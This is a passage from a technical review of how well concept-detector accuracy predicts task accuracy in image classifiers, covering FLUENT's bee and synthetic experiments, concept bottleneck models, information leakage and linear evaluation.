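The sweat bee rule scores close to zero because the detectors' outputs conflict with all four of its conditions. The bumble bee rule therefore wins with 80% confidence, even though one of its two detectors is wrong.

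The result changes if the dense-hair detector was right 98% of the time on its test set. A mistake by this detector then counts as very unlikely, so the bumble bee rule's score falls to 0.0072 and the hairy leg rule's score rises to 0.0098. FLUENT picks the wrong rule, even though the classifier identified the bee correctly. A detector with high test accuracy can therefore hurt task performance more than a mediocre one if it makes more mistakes on the task's images than on its test set.

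### Results for the twelve backbones

Mirhaji and colleagues tested the detectors on images with and without each concept, and measured rule accuracy on 300 synthetic images and 600 bee photographs. The synthetic results below come from their largest training sets, which had 5,000 images per class for the classifier and, for the detectors, 500 images with each concept and 500 without it. "Label" is the classifier's accuracy, and the brackets give the pretraining method, data or recipe.

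| Accuracy (%) | Synthetic: label | Concept | Rule | Bees: label | Concept | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-L (fine-tuned) | 99.3 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 85.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (FCMAE only) | 94.7 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-152 (A1h) | 40.3 | 73.6 | 47.7 | 84.7 | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50 (A1h) | 51.0 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 66.7 |
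| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7 | 92.8 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 84.3 |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | 97.7 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 66.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP 2) | 99.0 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 58.5 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 99.3 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 80.8 | 84.1 | 63.2 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-1k) | 99.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 82.2 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-22k) | 99.0 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| SwinV2-S | 99.3 | 91.9 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 83.5 |

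Comparing the two ConvNeXt V2-L backbones best shows why measuring concept accuracy is useful. They share an architecture, and both predict the synthetic class correctly more than 94% of the time, but their rule accuracies are 93.7% and 54.0%. Their concept accuracies show a similar gap, at 93.3% and 56.9% respectively.

The weaker of the two backbones had only masked-autoencoder pretraining. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes this method, which hides a large share of an image's patches, such as 75%, and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. FCMAE is a version for convolutional networks. The stronger backbone had the same pretraining and was then trained to classify labelled photographs.

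Half the images in each synthetic concept test contain the concept, so 56.9% is close to chance. A system that named the class correctly 94.7% of the time and then picked one of its two rules at random would reach a rule accuracy of about 47%, so the weaker backbone's 54.0% is not much better.

It is less clear how its classifier did so well when its detectors could barely find the concepts. More training data doesn't explain this, because the classifier got 95.7% with only 500 images per class. Mirhaji and colleagues didn't rule out that the classifier used the image backgrounds to identify the class.

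On the synthetic images, ResNet-50's classifier is right only 39.0% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. But its concept accuracy is 79.9%, and the rules that FLUENT picks belong to the right class 85.3% of the time. The concepts therefore often lead FLUENT to a rule for the right class even when the classifier is wrong.

### Four backbones give a misleading correlation

The paper's main results table lists only four backbones: ResNet-50, the fine-tuned ConvNeXt V2-L, ViT-B/16 (DINO) and Swin-B (ImageNet-22k). The paper gives no correlation between concept and rule accuracy for these four, but readers can calculate it from the published scores.

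On the synthetic images, the mean concept accuracy of the four is 90.3% and the mean rule accuracy is 88.7%. The differences from these means are:

| | Concept accuracy | Rule accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | -10.4 | -19.0 | 197.6 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-22k) | 4.9 | 6.0 | 29.4 |

The products add up to 262.0. The squared differences add up to 147.4 for concept accuracy and 486.0 for rule accuracy, so

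$$r = \frac{262.0}{\sqrt{147.4 \times 486.0}} \approx 0.98$$

ResNet-50 contributes three quarters of the correlation's numerator. The other three backbones have a correlation of -0.38, which is mostly noise because their rule accuracies differ by only 3 points, and rule accuracy on 300 images has a margin of error of almost 3 points near 94%. The Spearman correlation of all four is 0.4.

On the bee photographs, the Pearson correlation between concept accuracy and rule accuracy across the same four backbones is only 0.25, because ResNet-50 has the lowest concept accuracy but the second-highest rule accuracy. The Spearman correlation is again 0.4. Someone who saw only the main table might therefore conclude that concept accuracy predicts rule accuracy very well on synthetic images and hardly at all on bees.

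The correlations are different when all twelve backbones are included. Mirhaji and colleagues report the Spearman correlations in their appendix, and the Pearson correlations can be calculated from the table above.

| Concept accuracy against rule accuracy | Synthetic | Bees |
|---|---|---|
| Four backbones, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Four backbones, Spearman | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Twelve backbones, Pearson | 0.87 | 0.87 |
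| Twelve backbones, Spearman | 0.90 | 0.76 |

With twelve models, the 95% interval around 0.87 runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. The synthetic correlation doesn't depend on the very weak FCMAE-only backbone, since leaving it out raises the Pearson coefficient to 0.92. On bees, leaving out the FCMAE-only backbone lowers Pearson to 0.80, and leaving out ResNet-50 raises both coefficients to about 0.95. ResNet-50 therefore accounts for most of the disagreement on bees, but there is no good reason to exclude it.

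The paper's main text also gives correlations of 0.92 for the synthetic images and 0.64 for bees, but these are between rule accuracy and the average confidence of the chosen rules, not between rule accuracy and concept accuracy. Confidence depends on the error rates that FLUENT assumes, so it can be high when those rates are too low. On bees, the fine-tuned ConvNeXt V2-L had an average confidence of 0.967 and chose the right rule 85.8% of the time. ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.770 and chose the right rule slightly more often.

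### Does concept accuracy add anything to label accuracy?

Anyone who builds this system also has the classifier's label accuracy, so concept accuracy is worth measuring only if it improves on label accuracy as a predictor of rule accuracy. It does on the synthetic images, where label accuracy has a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with rule accuracy, and the partial correlation between concept and rule accuracy, controlling for label accuracy, is 0.94.

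On bees, label accuracy predicts rule accuracy better than concept accuracy does, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 against 0.76. After controlling for label accuracy, the partial correlation between concept accuracy and rule accuracy is about -0.5, with a 95% interval from roughly -0.85 to 0.14, and it is about zero without ResNet-50. These results show no sign that concept accuracy helps to predict rule accuracy on bees once label accuracy is known. This makes sense because the bee's group already determines its rule.

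Concept accuracy and label accuracy are both reasonable guides for choosing a backbone. Choosing by concept accuracy would select Swin-B (ImageNet-22k) on both datasets. Its rule accuracy is the best on bees and 2.0 points below the best on the synthetic images, while a random choice would average 24.6 points below the best on bees and 16.3 points below on the synthetic images. Choosing by label accuracy would select the best backbone on the synthetic images, but on bees Swin-B ties with ConvNeXt V2-L, whose rule accuracy is 12.4 points lower.

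### Improving the detectors

The synthetic experiments also test whether raising concept accuracy raises rule accuracy, a test closer to the standard medicine uses for surrogate endpoints. For each concept, Mirhaji and colleagues trained detectors on 100, 200 or 500 examples with the concept and the same number without it, keeping the backbone and classifier the same. With the largest classifier training set, increasing the detectors' training examples from 100 to 500 of each kind raised both concept accuracy and rule accuracy for all twelve backbones.

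Backbones with larger gains in concept accuracy also tended to have larger gains in rule accuracy (Spearman correlation of about 0.81). ResNet-50 had the largest gains, from 71.3% to 79.9% in concept accuracy and from 35.3% to 69.7% in rule accuracy. Since FLUENT uses the detectors' answers directly, better detectors should improve its rule accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about tasks where the model never uses the probe.

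Small gains in concept accuracy predicted gains in rule accuracy less reliably. In the runs with 2,000 classifier images per class, going from 200 to 500 examples raised ConvNeXt V2-L's concept accuracy from 91.1% to 94.1%, but its rule accuracy fell from 89.7% to 89.0%. Rule accuracy can also change when the detectors stay the same. When the researchers used a larger sample to estimate how common each concept was, ResNet-50's rule accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.7%, although the estimates changed by at most 0.012. They ran each configuration with a single random seed, so the variation in scores between training runs is unknown.

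### Some concepts matter more than others

ViT-B/16 (DINO) has the highest rule accuracy on the synthetic images but only the third-highest concept accuracy, partly because its detector for the concept Yintar is only 77.5% accurate. Yintar is one of the four concepts that appear in no rule, so its detector doesn't affect which rule FLUENT picks.

Averaging only the 12 concepts that appear in rules raises the Spearman correlation from 0.90 to 0.94. For the four backbones in the main table, it rises from 0.4 to 0.8. This improvement needs no new experiments, only a list of the concepts the task uses.

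There is no such easy fix for the bee data. Every concept appears in at least one rule, and accuracy on dense hair alone has a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with rule accuracy, no better than the correlation for mean accuracy over all four concepts.

### Why errors don't simply multiply

A rule that mentions eight concepts gives the detectors eight chances to make a mistake. If each is right 93.3% of the time and their errors are independent, all eight are right with a probability of only

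$$0.933^8 \approx 0.57$$

Some tasks require every answer to be right. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a system that learned the rules of addition perfectly and recognised handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. Adding two $N$-digit numbers requires reading $2N$ digits, and the system's accuracy roughly followed $0.985^{2N}$. For two four-digit numbers, that is about 89%.

Yet the fine-tuned ConvNeXt V2-L, with a mean concept accuracy of 93.3%, picks the right synthetic rule 93.7% of the time. FLUENT can choose correctly even when some detectors are wrong, because it only has to score the correct rule above the other five. The classifier usually eliminates four of those. For a Kallow image, both remaining rules require Alorn or Vornex, so missing these patterns makes little difference to the choice. One rule also requires at least one of Krad and Zandool, while the other requires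 both to be absent. The second rule requires Frib or Voop as well, so other detectors can outweigh a mistake by the Krad detector.

Errors still accumulate when the detectors are less accurate. ViT-B/16 (MAE) classifies images almost as reliably as ViT-B/16 (DINO), but its concept accuracy is 13.4 points lower and its rule accuracy is 21.7 points lower. When more detectors are wrong about an image, the others are less able to compensate.

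### Why the bee results are different

On bees, using the concepts lowered accuracy for every backbone. Rule accuracy was between 1.5 and 21.8 points lower than label accuracy. The two would have been equal if FLUENT had always picked the rule for the class that the classifier predicted. For ConvNeXt V2-L, the classifier was right on 598 of the 600 photographs, but FLUENT picked a rule from a different class on 83 photographs. It picked the right rule 515 times, so all 83 changes must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

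One likely reason is that the detectors' test images differ from the task's photographs. Mirhaji and colleagues measured concept accuracy on curated examples of each concept, but rule accuracy on ordinary field photographs, where a leg may be hidden or the pollen gone. If the detectors make more mistakes on field photographs, FLUENT gives their outputs too much weight, as in the 98% example above. ResNet-50's less accurate detectors may have protected it, since FLUENT disagreed with the ResNet-50 classifier on only 43 photographs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 (MAE) has the same mean concept accuracy as ResNet-50, and FLUENT disagreed with its classifier on 134.

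The scoring formula also tends to give shorter rules higher scores, as the researchers acknowledge. The bumble bee rule has two concepts and the sweat bee rule has four, so the sweat bee score includes more factors below 1. The formula also estimates how common a combination of concepts is by multiplying their separate frequencies, which makes the sweat bee's combination look much rarer than it is. If the detectors were no better than coin tosses, these two effects together would make the bumble bee rule's concept score 72 times the sweat bee rule's. A backbone with weak detectors could therefore misclassify many sweat bees for reasons that have little to do with its concept accuracy. The synthetic rules avoid the length problem because they all have eight concepts.

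The bee scores are also less trustworthy than the synthetic ones because the datasets overlap. The researchers used all 600 test photographs when estimating the classifier's error rates, and 447 appear to come from the same bee observation as a training image. For the concept detectors, 21 of the 577 test entries duplicated a training source. The scores may overstate accuracy on photographs of new bees, and the ranking of backbones could also change.

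The backbones may also have changed during training. The researchers meant to freeze them, but in the two ResNets they checked, the running averages used to normalise activations differed from those in the pretrained versions. One of the two was ResNet-50, the outlier on bees. Pretraining alone therefore may not explain the differences between backbones.

### Concept detectors can rely on backgrounds

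A detector may score well on curated images without recognising its concept, by relying on something that usually appears alongside the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how common this is across 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. They trained linear probes on activations from a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with each object and 50 without.

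In their first experiment, they trained probes to detect an object without showing them any examples of it. For horses, they first trained an ordinary probe and collected the images without horses that it had mistaken for images of horses. They then trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without horses. The second probe could learn only what the false positives had in common, such as pasture.

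They then tested both kinds of probe on images with and without the real object. Across all 148 objects, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained without the object averaged 74%. The two kinds of probe also used similar directions in the activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy could therefore come from the object's surroundings.

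In the second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random image that didn't contain the object. They call accuracy on these altered images hard accuracy, and chance is 50%. They also trained probes using outlines of the objects, so that the parts of the image that counted towards a "yes" had to match the object's position.

| Probe | Normal accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) |
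|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Trained with object outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Standard, ignoring position | 84.8 | 57.1 |
| Trained with outlines, ignoring position | 72.8 | 60.7 |

The standard probe loses almost all of its advantage over chance when the background changes. The outline-trained probes have lower normal accuracy but higher hard accuracy, so choosing by normal accuracy would select the probe that does worse on new backgrounds. Some of the drop may occur because the pasted images differ from the natural images ResNet-50 was trained on, but that alone wouldn't explain why probes trained to rely on the object lost so much less.

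The bee detectors could have a similar problem. A green head and thorax is a sign of two of the six species, so a detector for it could learn other features of those species, or the plants they visit, and still do well on the curated test. Mirhaji and colleagues didn't measure hard accuracy, so it is unknown how much their detectors rely on such cues. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes the same risk in models that classify images through predicted concepts, whose concept detectors may use parts of the image irrelevant to whether the concept is present.

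Such shortcuts don't always hurt task performance. If sweat bees in the field photographs visit the same plants as those in the curated images, a detector that recognises the plants will still help to find the right rule. Concept scores can even help a classifier by carrying class information that isn't part of the concept's meaning. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found such information in the magnitude of a bird classifier's features. But a detector that relies on plants will probably fail once the bees are photographed somewhere else, and this failure can't be predicted from its accuracy on the original test images.

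## Concept and task accuracy in concept bottleneck models

A probe can read a concept from a model that never uses it. A concept bottleneck model is designed to rule this out, because it has to predict the label from its concept scores alone. (FLUENT doesn't have this restriction, since it also receives a class from a separate classifier.)

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and to identify bird species in photographs from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bird photographs cover 200 species and come from the CUB dataset. The first part of the model, $g$, turns an image $x$ into concept scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The second part, $f$, turns those scores into a label, and for the birds it is a single linear layer. A user can overwrite a score, for example to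 indicate that there is no bone spur, and see whether the label changes.

### Three ways to train the model

In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the annotated concepts and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time, when $f$ receives predictions with mistakes it never saw in training. In sequential training, $g$ comes first and $f$ then learns from its predictions, so $f$ can adapt to scores that are often wrong. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

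$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where $y$ is the true label, $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ near zero, the model is an ordinary classifier whose concept scores needn't match the concepts. With a very large $\lambda$, it behaves like a sequentially trained model. Only joint training lets the task labels influence the concept scores.

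Koh and colleagues compared the three with a standard classifier trained without concepts, and used linear probes to measure the classifier's concept error. Knee errors are root mean square errors on a grade from 0 to 3.

| Error | Birds: species (%) | Birds: concepts (%) | Knees: grade | Knees: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 3.4 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 3.4 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
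| Joint | 19.9 | 3.1 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard, with probes | 17.5 | 9.3 | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The researchers concluded that, overall, there was no trade-off between concept accuracy and task accuracy. The knee results support this, since the bottleneck models were at least as good as the standard model at both. The results on CUB, the bird dataset, are less clear. The standard model was the best at naming species and the worst on concepts, and the researchers note some trade-off on CUB alongside their plot of the two errors. They also chose $\lambda$ for the joint models by selecting for the highest task accuracy among models that kept high concept accuracy, which would tend to hide a trade-off.

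### The sign depends on what changes

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* gives a more systematic comparison. The researchers built a single template and changed one part at a time. In the template, a backbone computes features at each position $(u,v)$ in the image, and a head turns them into a vector $z_i(u,v)$ for concept $i$. The concept's score is the best match anywhere in the image between this vector and a learned concept vector $p_i$, measured by cosine similarity:

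$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big)$$

To measure task accuracy, they froze the concept scores and trained a linear probe to predict the species from them alone. The probe's accuracy therefore shows how much information about the species the scores contain. The backbones were ResNet50, whose features each depend on most or all of the image, and BagNets, whose features each depend on a small square patch (33, 17 or 9 pixels wide).

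| Backbone | Heads | Trained on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts | 77.2 | 20.6 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts | 84.0 | 32.0 |
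| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Replacing the separate heads with one shared head lowered both concept and task accuracy on both backbones. With a shared head, every concept has to match the same vector at a given position. If the vectors for "red wing" and "striped wing" are at right angles, no single vector can have a cosine above 0.71 with both, so a patch that shows a red striped wing can't score highly on both concepts. The concept scores become less accurate and give the probe less information about the species.

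Adding species training to BagNet-33 raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. AUROC for the concepts also fell, from 83% to 72%, so a badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain the drop. Species training changes the concept scores to help separate the species, even if those scores no longer match the concept labels. Someone choosing between these two models by concept accuracy would pick the one with 12 points lower species accuracy.

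Concept accuracy therefore predicted species accuracy well when the heads or the patch size changed, but poorly when the training objective changed. The correlation across all seven rows, calculated from the published scores, is 0.46, and it rises to 0.77 without the row with species training. Neither number is strong evidence about concept bottleneck models in general, because both depend on which variations the researchers included.

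Joint training slightly improved concept accuracy in the 2020 bird experiments, so it does not always reduce it. The audit tried joint training in its template on only one backbone, and its researchers acknowledge that changing the backbone may alter more than the patch size.

### Labels for the species or for the photograph

The concept accuracies above also depend on unusual labels. CUB's original annotations describe individual photographs, but they are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with class-level labels chosen by majority vote. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs were labeled "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. The knee X-rays have image-level labels, which can differ between two patients with the same grade.

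With class-level labels, a model can get every concept right by recognising the species and predicting the attributes assigned to it. It would even be marked right about a bird's legs when they are out of the picture. Part of the concept score therefore measures species recognition, which builds a positive correlation between concept accuracy and task accuracy into the dataset.

The audit found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of photograph–concept pairs, so a model that matched the image-level annotations perfectly would score about 82% on the class-level test. A concept bottleneck model trained on class-level labels scored 94.6% on that test but 81.1% against the image-level annotations. Some of the 13.5-point difference comes from annotation mistakes rather than inflation, since a single crowd worker annotated each photograph. But when the researchers kept only annotations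 that the workers were sure about, agreement between the two sets rose only to about 84%.

The labels also affected which part of the image a model used. BagNet scores can be traced to image patches, so the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring patch was close to the right part of the bird. With class-level labels, the patch was close for 80% of the head concepts tested but only 18% of the body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict attributes of the body. With image-level labels, the figures were 59% and 46%.

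*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner example, using images of three playing cards in which each card is a concept and the poker hand is the task. In the class-level version, every straight flush consists of the two, three and four of hearts. The two and the four of hearts never appear apart, so a detector for one can score perfectly by recognising the other. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, showed that the model predicted most cards from the wrong part of the image. When the researchers dealt the cards at random, concept accuracy was almost the same (99.93%) and the model mostly used the right card. The 99.99% therefore overstates how well the first model recognises individual cards, even though every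 test label is correct.

Class-level labels don't always raise concept accuracy. On chest X-rays, Furby and colleagues measured 75% with image-level labels and 58% to 64% with class-level labels, though the class-level versions also had far fewer images.

*SUB* (2025) directly tests whether bird models recognize attributes outside their usual combinations, using synthetic images in which one attribute of a species has been swapped for another. Human annotators identified the new attribute with 94.0% accuracy, while every concept bottleneck model tested scored below chance (50%). Some of the models may answer "no" too often, since one scored 91.6% at no longer reporting the old attribute but 11.2% at detecting the new one.

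### How class information leaks through concept scores

A detector that gets every concept right can still pass extra information to the label predictor. Suppose two equally common species both have hooked beaks. The detector gives birds of the first species a score of 0.9 and birds of the second a score of 0.7. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as "hooked beak" and concept accuracy is 100%. But the label predictor can learn that any score above 0.8 means the first species, and so classify every bird correctly using a concept that the two species share.

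Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In the example, the true concept $C_i$ reveals nothing about the species $Y$, while the score $\hat{C}_i$ reveals it completely, which is one bit. Scores can also leak information about other concepts. In the class-level card models, the score for the four of clubs predicted whether the six and nine of diamonds were present.

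Rounding the concept scores to yes or no removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, so a drop in task accuracy after rounding is a sign of leakage. The audit applied this test to jointly trained concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and to concept embedding models (CEMs), a variant that passes a vector per concept to the label predictor. "Own" is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor. The last two columns give the accuracy of probes that predict the species from the scores or from the rounded answers.

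| Labels | Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Own (%) | From scores (%) | From yes/no answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | CBM | 80.2 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Image-level | CEM | 79.8 | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Class-level | CBM | 94.8 | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Class-level | CEM | 94.9 | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

With image-level labels, rounding lowered accuracy by 5.1 points for the CBM and 13.5 for the CEM. Accuracy for the CEM had already dropped 15.3 points when the probe received only the CEM's scores, because much of the information about the species was in its concept vectors. The CEM's own task accuracy was 9.3 points higher than the CBM's, but its concept accuracy was slightly lower.

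With class-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, but the models may still have leaked information. Each species has its own combination of 112 yes-or-no labels, so the rounded answers can identify the species by themselves. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard CBMs, which predict the label only from rounded answers. This blocks the kind of leakage in the beak example, but a hard CBM trained on class-level labels can still predict its concepts by recognising the species.

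The best classifier in the audit that used only CUB's image-level annotations named the correct species 37.5% of the time. The models in the table do much better, so they probably get a good deal of information from outside the annotated concepts. Some of this extra accuracy may be legitimate, because a model can detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label doesn't record and may make fewer mistakes than a crowd worker.

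Another experiment suggests that vector lengths carry some of this information. In a standard CBM, a concept's score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 reduced concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Lost leakage may not explain the whole drop in species accuracy, since all the concepts in this model share one feature vector and fixed lengths make them compete, as in the shared-head experiment.

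High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence of good concepts, and a low leakage score isn't sufficient evidence either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the label the predicted concepts contained than the true ones. Leakage was 0.052 for a CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and doesn't use its concepts.

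### Giving a model someone else's concepts

If a detector encodes information in a way that only its own label predictor has learned to decode, another model's label predictor shouldn't be able to use that information. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on CUB by jointly training five copies of a model from different random seeds and swapping detectors and label predictors between them. They did this for standard joint training and for two methods meant to reduce leakage.

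The detectors were fairly good. Their balanced accuracy averaged 90% or 91% over the 112 concepts, depending on the training method. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on images with the concept and on images without it, so chance is 50%. Every detector scored at least 60% and passed a permutation test against chance.

They then froze the label predictors and gave them the true concepts. Accuracy was 98% to 100%. In one test, they shuffled which concept went to which input, so the value for "red wing" might go to the input for "hooked beak". This doesn't change the number of concepts present in each image, so a predictor that only counted them would have been just as accurate. Accuracy fell to about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. In a second test, they shuffled each concept's values among the images, keeping each concept as common as before, and accuracy again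 fell to about 0.5%. The label predictors therefore depended on which concepts were present together. Because these tests use true concepts, they don't show how the detectors find them.

Swapping in another model's detector made little difference. Average species accuracy fell from 70.7% to 70.2% under standard joint training and by less than a point under the other two methods, so the test shows no sign of a private code. But all five detectors learned from the same labels, which must be class-level, given how well the true concepts identify the species. If every detector used the head to predict the colour of the belly, they would still be interchangeable. The swap test can't detect a shortcut that all the models share, so this result is compatible with the audit's findings about which parts of the image the models use.

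The result was very different when the concepts had less weight in training. The researchers made simple images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts (three shapes, three colours, two sizes and two positions) and five classes. They then trained joint models on these images with three values of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Task accuracy (%) | With another model's detector (%) | With true concepts (%) | Concept accuracy (%) |
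|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 33.8 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 23.3 | 51.6 |

Task accuracy is practically constant, so it can't reveal that the concept scores no longer represent the concepts they are named after. At the lowest $\lambda$, they describe the image less accurately than a detector that always answered "no", which would be right 60% of the time because each image has exactly four of the ten concepts. The label predictor also does little better than chance (20%) when it receives the true concepts, because it has learned to use a different encoding. Training each detector with five label predictors instead of one helped somewhat, raising accuracy after a swap at $\lambda = 0.1$ from 26.1% to 48.6%.

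Koh and colleagues found a milder case in 2020. A joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$ made slightly larger errors after they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. That value of $\lambda$ doesn't by itself indicate a problem, because their joint bird model also used it and had the lowest concept error of the three.

### When concept accuracy does limit task accuracy

These failures don't show that concept accuracy is unimportant. Suppose that the true concepts fully determine the label, that the label predictor knows the rule, and that it receives only yes-or-no answers. It can then go wrong only if at least one of those answers is wrong. With $k$ concepts and a mean concept accuracy of $a$,

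$$\text{task accuracy} \ge 1 - k(1-a)$$

With ten concepts detected at 99.5% accuracy, the formula guarantees at least 95% accuracy on the task. With 112 concepts at 95.7%, the figure for the swapped bird models, the detector gets almost five wrong per photograph on average, and the formula gives no guarantee. As with FLUENT, some mistakes won't change the result, but here the label predictor has no other information to correct the rest, so two photographs with the same detector answers get the same label.

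The swap experiment shows this limit fairly directly, even though its models used scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The label predictors classified almost every bird correctly from true concepts and about 71% from predicted ones, so nearly all the mistakes came from the detectors. One of the five jointly trained detectors produced 66% to 68% species accuracy with every label predictor, while the other four produced 71% to 72%, so improving that detector would have helped where changing the label predictor did not.

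The knee X-rays are close to the ideal case because radiologists use the same clinical findings to assign the grade. Correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Improving concept accuracy makes sense in such a model, provided that $\lambda$ is large enough for the scores to still represent the concepts.

The limit is much less useful if the concepts leave out something the task needs. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a task built from photographs of celebrities, in which eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes but the model gets concept labels for only six. Even perfect predictions of those six leave four possible classes. If the other two attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the first six, a model without leakage could be right at most 25% of the time.

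In another task, the model must predict whether two random arrows point in roughly the same direction. The two concepts only indicate which side of a fixed line each arrow is on, and the best possible rule based on them is right 75% of the time. CEMs scored up to 45 points higher than ordinary CBMs, although all the models had similar concept accuracy. The gap is so large partly because the label predictor was linear, and a linear predictor can't properly use a rule that depends on whether two concepts have the same value.

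*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage isn't always a fault, because forcing a model to rely on an incomplete set of concepts can make it much less accurate. When the concepts are incomplete, a classifier's accuracy when given the true concepts may be more useful to know than concept accuracy, and researchers can measure it before they train a concept detector.

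## Linear evaluation as a forecast of fine-tuned accuracy in vision

In linear evaluation, researchers score a model by the test accuracy of a linear probe trained on the task's own classes, whereas concept detectors read a few named properties from the model. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the probe's test accuracy shows how much semantic information the features contain and how easy it is to extract.

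Researchers have long used this score to rank self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. But people who adopt such a model often fine-tune it, so the ranking is useful to them only if it still holds afterwards. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's feature vector for image $x$ and $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights, linear evaluation solves

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(W f_{\theta_0}(x_i)+b,\ y_i\big)$$

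where $y_i$ is the correct class and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. Fine-tuning minimises the same sum over $\theta$ as well as $W$ and $b$, starting from $\theta_0$. The forecast fails when some models improve much more than others once their weights can change.

### The SimCLR results of 2020

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, then trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and copies of different photographs dissimilar ones. The researchers called linear evaluation a proxy for representation quality and based most of their design choices on it.

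They also tested the proxy by pretraining ResNet-50 for 50 to 3,200 epochs (passes through the data) and comparing linear and fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes. The two were almost linearly correlated. This is a fairly easy test, because longer pretraining improves both scores.

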